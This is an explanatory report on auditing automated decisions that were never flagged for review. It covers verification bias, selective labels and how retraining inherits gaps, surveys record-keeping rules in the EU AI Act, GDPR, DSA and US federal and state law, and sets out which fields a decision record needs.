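# Auditing the automated decisions that nobody flagged: records, sampling and review

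## Why reviewing only flagged decisions hides errors

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, a payment or a piece of content by applying a rule or a statistical model, without anyone considering the individual case. Benefits offices use such software to pay or suspend claims, banks to stop suspicious transfers, and online platforms to take down posts. Legal definitions are narrower. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, covers only decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

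Most of these systems also raise flags. A flag is a mark that a rule, score or model sets on a decision, usually so that a person will review it. A high fraud score might raise one, as might a claim whose bank details changed the week before. An unflagged decision takes effect without that review. As the software runs, it writes timed entries to a file called a log. The auditor most needs the log's decision records. Each contains what the system stored about a single decision, including its inputs, the version of the rule or model, the score, the outcome and what followed. Auditing means selecting some decisions after they have been made and checking each against the evidence and the rules that should have governed it. What an audit can find depends on which decisions the auditor selects.

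A hypothetical benefits agency makes 1,000,000 automated payment decisions a year, and its system flags 20,000 of them. Caseworkers review every flagged decision and find that in 8,000 the system was about to pay too much, pay too little, or refuse someone who qualified. The agency therefore knows that 40% of the flagged decisions were wrong, but not how many errors there were among the other 980,000.

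### The four cells

Every decision was either flagged or unflagged, and either right or wrong.

| | Decision wrong | Decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then reviewed | 8,000 | 12,000 (false alarms) | 20,000 |
| Unflagged | unknown (misses) | unknown | 980,000 |
| All decisions | unknown | unknown | 1,000,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases fills the top row of the table and leaves the row beneath it empty, however many caseworkers the agency employs. A miss is a wrong decision that was not flagged. The miss rate, which statisticians call the false omission rate, is the share of unflagged decisions that are misses. Recall is the share of all wrong decisions that were flagged. For this agency, recall is 8,000 divided by the sum of 8,000 and the number of misses.

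With 800 misses among the 980,000, recall would be 91% and the agency could reasonably be pleased with its system, but with 72,000 misses recall would be 10%. The review files would look the same in both cases, and 40% of flags would still be right. If the agency raised the score at which a flag appears, only the most suspicious cases would reach a caseworker, and the share of flags that are right would probably go up, along with the number of misses. A manager who answers only for the share of flags that are right would report this as an improvement.

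Real agencies have also lacked data on the cases their tools did not flag. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) examined a tool the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to select investment advisers' disclosures for closer attention. They knew of no serious attempt to compare its flags with an investigator's own reading, "particularly for disclosures that were not flagged". They also thought agencies have little incentive to make this comparison, because they are rewarded for advertising successes.

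### When the flag is itself the adverse outcome

The table assumes that a flag sends the case to a person. In many systems the flag itself causes the harm, because the software blocks the payment, removes the post or freezes the account, and no member of staff sees the case unless the person affected appeals. The top row is then empty as well. Most of the available evidence comes from unflagged cases, for example when a customer reports a fraudulent payment that the system let through. Nobody knows how many honest customers the system blocked.

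Reviewers can judge a removed post by reading it, but nobody can observe whether the account holder would have disputed a blocked payment, because it never went through. *Patching the Blind Spots*, by Qu, Wang and colleagues at eBay (2026), describes an e-commerce platform with this problem. A rule engine and a screening model filter transactions before the platform records them for training, so its fraud model trains only on approved transactions. To find out how the model performs on the rest, the platform approves a small group of payments regardless of their score and tracks what happens to them.

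An auditor therefore has to find out what a flag does in a system before deciding which cells are empty. In the invented agency, a flag sends a case to a caseworker, so the empty cells are the ones for unflagged cases.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers Ransohoff and Feinstein described this statistical problem in 1978 as work-up bias, and Begg and Greenes named it verification bias in 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first, cheaper test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it.

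Cronin and Vickers work through a hypothetical case with 500 patients, in which a scan plays the part of the flag and a biopsy the part of the review:

- Of 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those prove to have cancer.
- Of 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 of those prove to have cancer.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall (doctors say sensitivity) of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400 patients. If one in eight of those 400 has cancer, the scan missed 50 cancers. It detected about 67, two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so its recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

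The corrected figure depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, recall would be 77%; with one cancer it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Begg and Greenes's correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose those 40 patients because of other symptoms, the 40 do not represent the 400 well.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came close to filling all four cells because it offered every participant a biopsy. It enrolled nearly 19,000 men with PSA levels of 3 ng/ml or under and followed them for seven years. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men in the placebo group who were found to have cancer had normal PSA results and normal physical examinations throughout. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports that about 15% of men with a normal examination and a PSA below the usual threshold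 of 4 had cancer. Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that finding them would have helped no one, so a count of misses needs some measure of how much each one matters. A benefits agency likewise has to decide how much it matters when a payment is a few pence out.

Researchers often overlooked verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several reviews of the medical literature. In one, Greenes and Begg examined 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

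In machine learning this is called the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from and that evaluators score it against. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. Evaluators can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only in cases the agency decided to investigate. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that the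 evaluator hopes to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this problem, called contraction, which relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have held, so researchers can observe how those people behave. An agency that applies one threshold to every claim can't make this comparison, because its system is equally strict in every case.

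### How a retrained model inherits the gap

Suppose the agency now trains a new model on its 20,000 reviewed cases. Those cases include no examples of the kinds of error the old flag missed, so the new model can't learn from them. Adding the 980,000 unflagged decisions to the training data, labeled as correct, would be worse, because every missed error would then be an example of a good decision.

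Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how bad this can get. Retraining once on observed outcomes alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of permitted models allows. Their proof uses a very small example, which reads naturally as a lending problem:

1. Every applicant would repay. One in ten has a certain trait and the rest do not.
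2. The model has a single weight, zero or positive, which raises the score of applicants with the trait and lowers everyone else's by the same amount. The lender accepts scores of zero or more.
3. With any positive weight, only applicants with the trait receive loans, and all of them repay.
4. Retraining on their records drives the weight to its maximum, and the model rates the other nine-tenths of applicants as badly as it can.

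If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best permitted weight would be zero, and the lender would accept all of them. Applicants do not change their behaviour at any point in the example, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

Qu and colleagues measured how much retraining harms fraud models in practice, rather than in a worst case built for a proof. Using the e-commerce payments, they tested updated models on the group that the platform had approved regardless of score. Even a minimal update lowered recall by 7.7 percentage points at the same precision (the share of flags that are right). A cruder update, with 100 extra rounds of training, lowered precision by 35 points at the same recall. On a public benchmark of bank-account fraud, where the training and test populations match, the same 100 rounds changed each measure by less than half a point. The contrast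 supports their explanation that selection in the training data caused the harm, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and the researchers were comparing retraining with a method of their own.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates repeated updates to a credit-compliance screen that flags too many cases after a change in the rules. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see the false alarms but not most of the misses. When the updating program kept any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest batch, the screen ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged in 49 of 90 runs. False alarms fell because the screen had largely stopped flagging some kinds of case. The data were synthetic and the proposed changes came from a random search, so the result does not predict how often this would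 happen at a real lender. It does show that a small audit of unflagged cases is of little use if its findings are not weighted, because each miss found in a 5% sample represents about twenty misses and the updating program counted it as one.

### Why complaints do not fill the gap

The agency cannot rely on complaints to find its errors, because many of the people affected see no reason to complain. Someone who receives too much money seldom writes in and may not have noticed. Someone who is wrongly refused may not know the rules well enough to see the mistake, or may assume that the computer had information they didn't. Those who do complain are likely to be the ones with time, confidence or an adviser, and they resemble the patients who had a biopsy because of other symptoms. The agency can use their cases to prove that an error exists, but not to estimate how many errors there are among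 the 980,000.

Reports from staff also can't establish how often a system makes errors, because they cover only the cases staff happened to see. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Such testimony is a good reason to investigate, but estimating the error rate requires a random sample of cases.

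Complaints can also fail even when they arrive early and concern a real fault. In September 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) published a review of payments it had wrongly stopped. *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) traces the errors to a gap in the legislation on the Winter Energy Payment and a backlog in new annual checks on clients' circumstances. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026) reports that the bill behind those checks came with a note that automated decision-making would run parts of them. It is less clear whether software or staff carried out each suspension.

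*Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written News Wire article, gives the fullest chronology. A staff member asked about the stopped payments on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began. Clients and frontline staff kept asking for three months, some through MPs' offices, and were told each time that the system was working as the law required. This was true, because the law lacked an exemption its drafters had meant to include, so anyone who checked a complaint against the rule as written would have found the decision correct. Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August.

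The ministry eventually had to search its own records to find the people affected. It first counted 14,862 pensioners and veterans who had lost the winter payment, then found two more groups, which brought the total to 16,270, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. For the backlog, staff went through about 51,000 client records one at a time and found 2,460 people with a wrongly suspended main benefit and 11,990 with wrongly suspended supplementary payments, News Wire reports. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, told people who had lost the winter payment that they did not need to do anything (*Winter Energy Payment update*).

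### The order of work

To fill the empty row, the invented agency has to complete a series of tasks, and the early ones limit the later ones. It starts by identifying the records and checks that the law already requires. Next it decides what each decision record must contain, then makes sure that every decision has a record, because a decision without one can never enter a sample. It can only then draw a random sample of unflagged decisions, which lets it estimate the misses. Reviewers judge the sampled decisions. Each fault they find calls for a look-back, a search of stored records for earlier cases of the same fault. The agency can search only as far back as the retention period, the time it keeps a record before deleting it. Finally, a named person needs both the authority and the obligation to act on the findings, whether by paying arrears, changing the rule or moving the threshold.

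## Finding out which records the law requires

The law requires the invented benefits agency to keep some records even if it never audits anything, so it makes sense to start with those. For each law, the agency needs to know whether it must keep records of every decision or only adverse ones, how long it must keep them, and whether anyone has to look at them. An adverse decision goes against the person concerned, as when software refuses a claim or removes a post. Software can refuse a claim without flagging it and can flag a claim it was about to pay, so adverse decisions are not the same as flagged ones. Records of only adverse decisions can help an auditor find people the system wrongly refused, but not people it overpaid.

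### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex to the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. The entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it does not cover a bank's model for blocking suspicious payments. The Act's preamble also excludes software that carries out rules written entirely by people. If the agency's program only looks up rates in a table, the Act may not apply to it at all.

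Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and it took effect three days later.

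Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system released before the relevant date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank could therefore use a credit-scoring model released in November 2027 for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, so the agency's existing system has until then.

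### What the logs must make possible

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's own monitoring. Article 12 does not distinguish adverse decisions from favourable ones. It also does not list what to store about each decision, so a provider could argue that a log of warnings and version changes is enough.

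The law lists the required log contents in detail for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list. The log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. There is a good reason not to store every face that passes a camera, but if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log contains no image of that person and an auditor can't discover the miss from it.

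The Act's rule on human review has the same gap. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, migration and border work. The article does not require anyone to check searches that produced no match.

### Six months for logs and ten years for documents

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

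Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a supplier hosts the agency's software and stores the logs, Article 26(6) does not require the agency to obtain copies. The agency would have to secure access in the contract.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. These documents describe the system but don't record its individual decisions. Eight years after launch, an inspector could read how the provider tested the system but find no log entry more than six months old. If the agency deleted logs at the minimum age and then found a fault that had been present for a year, it would have no logs for about the first six months of the fault, a period in which it makes about 490,000 unflagged decisions.

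### Whether anyone has to look

The Act's articles on logging, human oversight, monitoring and enforcement do not require anyone to sample unflagged decisions. Article 72 comes closest by requiring providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, so that they can judge whether each system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. A provider probably cannot judge the accuracy of a flagging system from the flagged cases alone, so a regulator might reasonably argue that Article 72 implies some sampling.

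Article 15 weakens the argument because it requires providers to declare a system's accuracy without fixing which measure they use. A provider needs to know about misses if it declares recall, but not if it declares only the share of flags that are right, which it can check from the reviewed cases. The European Commission could settle the point in its guidance and template for monitoring plans, which it has until 2 September 2027 to publish.

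A provider can also create a sampling duty through a system's instructions for use, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them and base their monitoring on them. If the instructions included a monthly review of 500 random unflagged decisions, the agency would have a legal reason to do it. The Act does not require providers to include such an instruction.

Article 15 also covers part of the retraining problem. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. Missing outcomes can cause such a loop. Under the article, developers can choose the remedy.

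Other provisions depend on somebody already suspecting a fault. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases, but an organisation that never examines unflagged decisions may not find out that one has occurred. National authorities can demand logs from a provider. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical tests if the documents do not show whether a breach occurred. Deployers that fail to keep their logs risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its public authorities.

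The 2026 amendments made it easier to audit for bias by extending the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it, provided that the use is strictly necessary. An agency might need such data to find out whether its misses fell mainly on one ethnic group. Orrick points out that the amendments do not require anyone to look for bias.

### Explanations for people who ask

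Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency can't know in advance who will ask, so it needs a record of every decision to be sure of answering. The article sets no deadline for asking, so the log may already have been deleted if someone asks in the seventh month.

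The start date of this right is unclear. The amendments postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not Articles 72 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Both articles concern only high-risk systems, however, and the definition does not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Anyone who relied on Article 86 before then would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before the definition applies.

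### The unfinished logging standard

Engineers hoping for a list of log fields will look to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard's contents as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached the final-draft stage in the spring.

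A companion European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one links it to the Act. Neither was final on 5 June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry from early 2026, lists 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European adoption of the international text. That would leave less than six months before the first deadline for high-risk systems.

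Organisations do not have to use the standard. Its legal value would come from Article 40, under which a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Until then, a provider has to make its own case that its logs satisfy Article 12.

### The GDPR's limit on storage

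The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets no minimum period for keeping decision records. Article 5 allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. It sets no fixed limit, so the organisation must choose a period and be able to justify it. The organisation may store data for longer for statistical purposes, with safeguards. The GDPR does not apply to data that no longer identify anyone, so the agency could keep its count of misses indefinitely after deleting the claims it had checked.

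Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. An organisation may make them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

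These rules matter most for unflagged decisions, since flagged claims go to a caseworker. But a caseworker who simply accepts the score may make little difference. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it.

The safeguards depend on the individual to act, however, so they miss the same errors that complaints miss. The GDPR's preamble says organisations should correct the causes of inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error. That supports regular checks, including random ones, but a preamble can't create a duty on its own.

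People can also request meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An organisation that has kept only the current version of its model may be unable to explain a decision made by an earlier one.

### Content that platforms restrict

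Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it restricts that content or the user's account. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people and stopping payments for it. The statement of reasons must disclose any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision. Online platforms, except the smallest, must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database.

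Article 17 requires no statement of reasons when the software examines a post and leaves it up. This excludes the largest group of decisions, including those on every harmful post that the software failed to recognise. Some of these posts leave other records, because the platform must tell a user who reports a post as illegal what it decided. A user who disagrees has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. A post that nobody reported has neither a statement of reasons nor a complaint.

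The DSA requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, usually once a year. Very large platforms must also pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. These duties do more than the AI Act to measure error, but the DSA does not require companies to check a random sample of the posts left up. A company could base its figure on the removals it reversed after an appeal, which would not count posts it wrongly left up.

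### US federal agencies

The Federal Records Act requires American federal agencies to document their decisions. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained how the Act applies to AI in memorandum AC 11.2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or builds it into one of its systems. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

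The five common uses in the memorandum all involve staff who search, summarise, draft, transcribe or revise text. An automated payment decision is different, but it is very probably a record under the same test, because the agency relies on the software's output to pay or refuse someone, and NARA says that record-keeping policies must protect the rights of people whom the government's actions affect. NARA also counts models and code written by or for an agency as likely records. This reasoning applies whether or not the decision was adverse or flagged.

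The status of a log is less certain. According to NARA, an audit trail that an agency captures and uses in official business, such as an investigation, is likely to be a record, while one that an employee keeps purely for convenience is likely to be a personal file. Qflow, which sells records software, objects in *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* (2026) that a later decision about how to use the same data can change their status. This is a problem for auditors, who often discover that a log matters only after a fault has come to light. A federal agency that plans random reviews should therefore classify its decision logs as records from the start.

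AI outputs have no single retention period. Each follows the schedule for its type of document, and agencies may dispose of federal records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. One general schedule permits quick disposal of "transitory" records, which agencies usually need for less than 180 days. But NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes from that category anything needed as evidence of decision-making, so an agency would struggle to defend treating its decision records as transitory. The memorandum covers keeping and disposing of records, and does not require anyone to check whether the decisions were right.

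### California, Colorado and consumer credit

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). These include records about any applicant or employee, so they cover people the software shortlisted as well as those it rejected. CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* lists selection criteria among the records employers must keep. The rules also apply to tools that only help a person decide, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*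 (2025).

California does not require employers to test their systems, but its regulations make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Employers therefore have an incentive to examine their decisions, at least for discrimination.

Colorado has moved away from compulsory checks. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The old law would have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The new one drops both and makes special provision for creditors and insurers, according to Marmor,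 Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

Colorado's new law requires a deployer to keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after a consequential decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. That wording doesn't clearly require a full record of each favourable decision. The duty to explain expressly covers only adverse outcomes. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The consumer can then ask for details such as the system's version number and the sources of the data.

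Where the Colorado law provides for human review, a trained person must consider the evidence and have authority to change the outcome. Constangy adds that the reviewer may not simply default to the software's answer. An internal audit could usefully hold its own reviewers to the same standard.

US credit law has required broader records for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep each application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the result for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, or generally 12 months for business credit. This applies to both approved and refused applications. For an existing account, the corresponding duty covers only adverse actions, such as closing it. An auditor could draw a sample of new loans from these files, but might find no record of the times when software reviewed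 an account and left it unchanged.

Regulation B requires no such sample. It encourages some voluntary testing by letting a lender that takes corrective action keep the results of a qualifying "self-test" confidential. To qualify, the test has to produce information that the lender couldn't get from its loan files, for example by sending in people who pose as applicants. A review of stored decisions doesn't qualify, so its findings could be used as evidence against the lender.

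### The answers side by side

| Rule | Which decisions it covers | How long records last | Whether anyone must look |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Relevant events, favourable or adverse; no general list of fields | At least six months, unless other law differs | Deployers must monitor the system; no sampling duty |
| AI Act, documents (Article 18) | None; the papers describe the system | Ten years after it goes on the market | Authorities may inspect them |
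| AI Act, monitoring (Article 72) | Performance overall | No period for decision records; monitoring lasts for the system's lifetime | Providers must analyse performance; no sampling duty |
| AI Act, explanation (Article 86) | Decisions that the person considers harmful | No period | Deployers must answer requests |
| GDPR | All personal data; extra rules for significant, solely automated decisions | No longer than necessary | Usually only if the person asks for human intervention |
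| DSA | Restrictions, but not unreported content left up | No general period for statements; at least six months to complain | Staff must take part in complaints; companies must publish error indicators |
| Federal Records Act | Material that meets the test for a record, whatever the outcome | Until an approved schedule allows disposal | No |
| California employment rules | Records about any applicant or employee | At least four years | No, but testing can count as evidence |
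| Colorado SB 26-189 | Compliance records; explanations for adverse outcomes only | At least three years after the decision, for deployers | A trained person, where the law provides for human review |
| Regulation B | All credit applications; only adverse actions on existing accounts | 25 months for consumers, generally 12 for businesses | No |

### Where the periods conflict

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs seldom conflicts directly with the GDPR's limit on keeping personal data. The minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and a legal duty to keep a log is normally a good reason for keeping it. Keeping records beyond six months is harder to justify. If the agency wants to keep identifiable records for three years to search for old errors, it has to show why that purpose needs three years and why fewer details would not be enough.

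California requires employers to keep hiring records for four years, but the GDPR recognises a legal obligation as grounds for processing personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law. For an applicant whom both laws protect, an employer therefore can't rely on the Californian rule alone and needs another ground, such as a legitimate interest in defending itself against claims. Nor can it simply apply the four-year period to everyone who applies in Europe.

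Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect may have to seek authorisation within 48 hours. If a court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must still document each use in the police file. They can meet both duties by recording that the search took place without keeping the images, but an auditor could not then check whether the system had identified the right person.

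Sensitive data used for bias checks raise a similar problem. The safeguards Orrick lists include timely deletion, so the agency may have to delete ethnicity data after one audit even though it would need them to repeat the comparison later. It could keep the totals for each group, but it couldn't recheck individual cases from those totals.

Minimum retention periods for related records can also end at different times. In Colorado, the deployer's three years run from the decision, while the developer's run from the creation of the record, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. If a developer documents a hiring tool on 1 March 2027 and an employer uses that version to reject someone on 1 September 2029, the developer may discard its document in March 2030, but the employer must keep its own records until September 2032. For the two and a half years in between, the employer's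 records could identify a version that nobody can describe any more, unless the employer obtained a copy of the documentation when it bought the tool.

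## Deciding what each decision record must contain

The laws in the previous section mostly leave the contents of a decision record to the organisation. The agency has to decide what to record before the system starts making decisions, because nobody can later recover an input the system has overwritten. A good record lets someone who was not involved find out what information the system had about a claim, why it raised no flag, and whether it should have.

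### Tracing a decision to its sources

Provenance is the recorded chain from source data through processing to a decision and its effects. The standard vocabulary for it comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, also publishes the technical standards for web pages. Its model, PROV for short, has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a claim form, an earnings figure or one version of a model.
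- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Calculating a payment is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Named relations connect the data, calculations and responsible parties in a decision record. In a benefits agency, for example, a calculation *used* an earnings figure and *generated* a payment decision. The payment software was *associated with* the calculation and *acted on behalf of* the agency. An auditor can follow these links back from a wrong payment to the earnings figure behind it, then forward from that figure to every other payment based on it.

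Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a corrected figure is a separate entity from the original. If an employer corrects someone's earnings in April, the record should keep both the corrected figure and the one the software read in March. The links show which inputs a calculation read, but a calculation can read an input without the input affecting the result, just as a painter, in W3C's example, can mix a colour and never put it on the canvas.

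PROV describes where things came from better than it describes judgement. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, points out that PROV lacks records of human overrides and indicators of decision quality. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV also cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The agency could use PROV to record that the software read a landlord's letter, but would need an extension to record that the letter contradicted the claim form.

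In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed applying these methods to chains of automated decisions that cross several organisations. For example, an employer's payroll program sends earnings to the tax authority, which sends them to the agency. A council may then grant free school meals to anyone the agency pays. A mistake in the payroll program can affect the meals, although nobody at the council has heard of the program. Decision provenance covers each decision, its inputs and its effects.

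Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture this information. With disclosed capture, programmers write the logging into the application, so it records only what they thought to include. If they put the logging in the code that raises flags, the application won't record unflagged decisions. With observed capture, the underlying platform records data as they move between programs, which misses less but produces far more material. Most organisations will probably need both methods.

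### Records from before and after the decision

Some faults begin long before any claim arrives. If the agency's managers asked a supplier for a model to detect overpayments, the system may never flag an underpayment, and no individual decision record will show why.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework for deciding what to record, called reviewability. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the outcome was the best one. The framework divides automated decision-making into four stages, each with its own records.

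| Stage | Typical records | What the agency's auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose of the system, impact assessments, contracts | Whether anyone asked for underpayments to be detected |
| Model building | Sources and cleaning of data, training choices, test results | Whether the model learned only from flagged cases |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, staff actions, consequences | What happened to a particular claim |
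| Investigation | Earlier audits, their findings, repairs, disclosures | Whether someone had already found the fault |

The agency can store the commissioning and model-building papers once for each version of the system and put the version number in each decision record, instead of copying the papers into a million records. This works only as long as the agency keeps the papers.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the decision-making stage show what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from written procedure. They also warn against recording everything, because a very large archive is hard to search and holds private information that others could misuse. They leave the choice of fields to each organisation.

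### The fields an unflagged decision needs

| Field | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the system saw them | Separate errors in the data from errors in the rules |
| Source and date of each input | Find other decisions that relied on the same faulty source |
| Model and rule versions | Run the decision again and list others made by the same version |
| Score | Compare the claim with others the model rated |
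| Threshold in force | Check whether the system should have raised a flag under its own settings |
| Rules that did not fire | Tell a check that found nothing from a check that never ran |
| Outcome and what followed | Compare what the person received with what they were due |
| Later corrections | See which facts changed after the decision, and when |
| Inclusion probability, if sampled | Work out how many decisions each reviewed case represents |

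Most logging systems record only the rules that fired, which leaves out everything that would explain why a decision was not flagged. Solozobov's proposed format, the Decision Event Schema, records one of three results for every rule the software evaluated: match, no match or error. With errors recorded, an auditor can discover, for example, that a fraud check had been failing for weeks and letting every claim through.

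Corrections should leave the original record unchanged. In the same schema, the system seals each record when it makes the decision, using a hash chain, which exposes later changes. Anything learned afterwards goes into a new record linked to the original.

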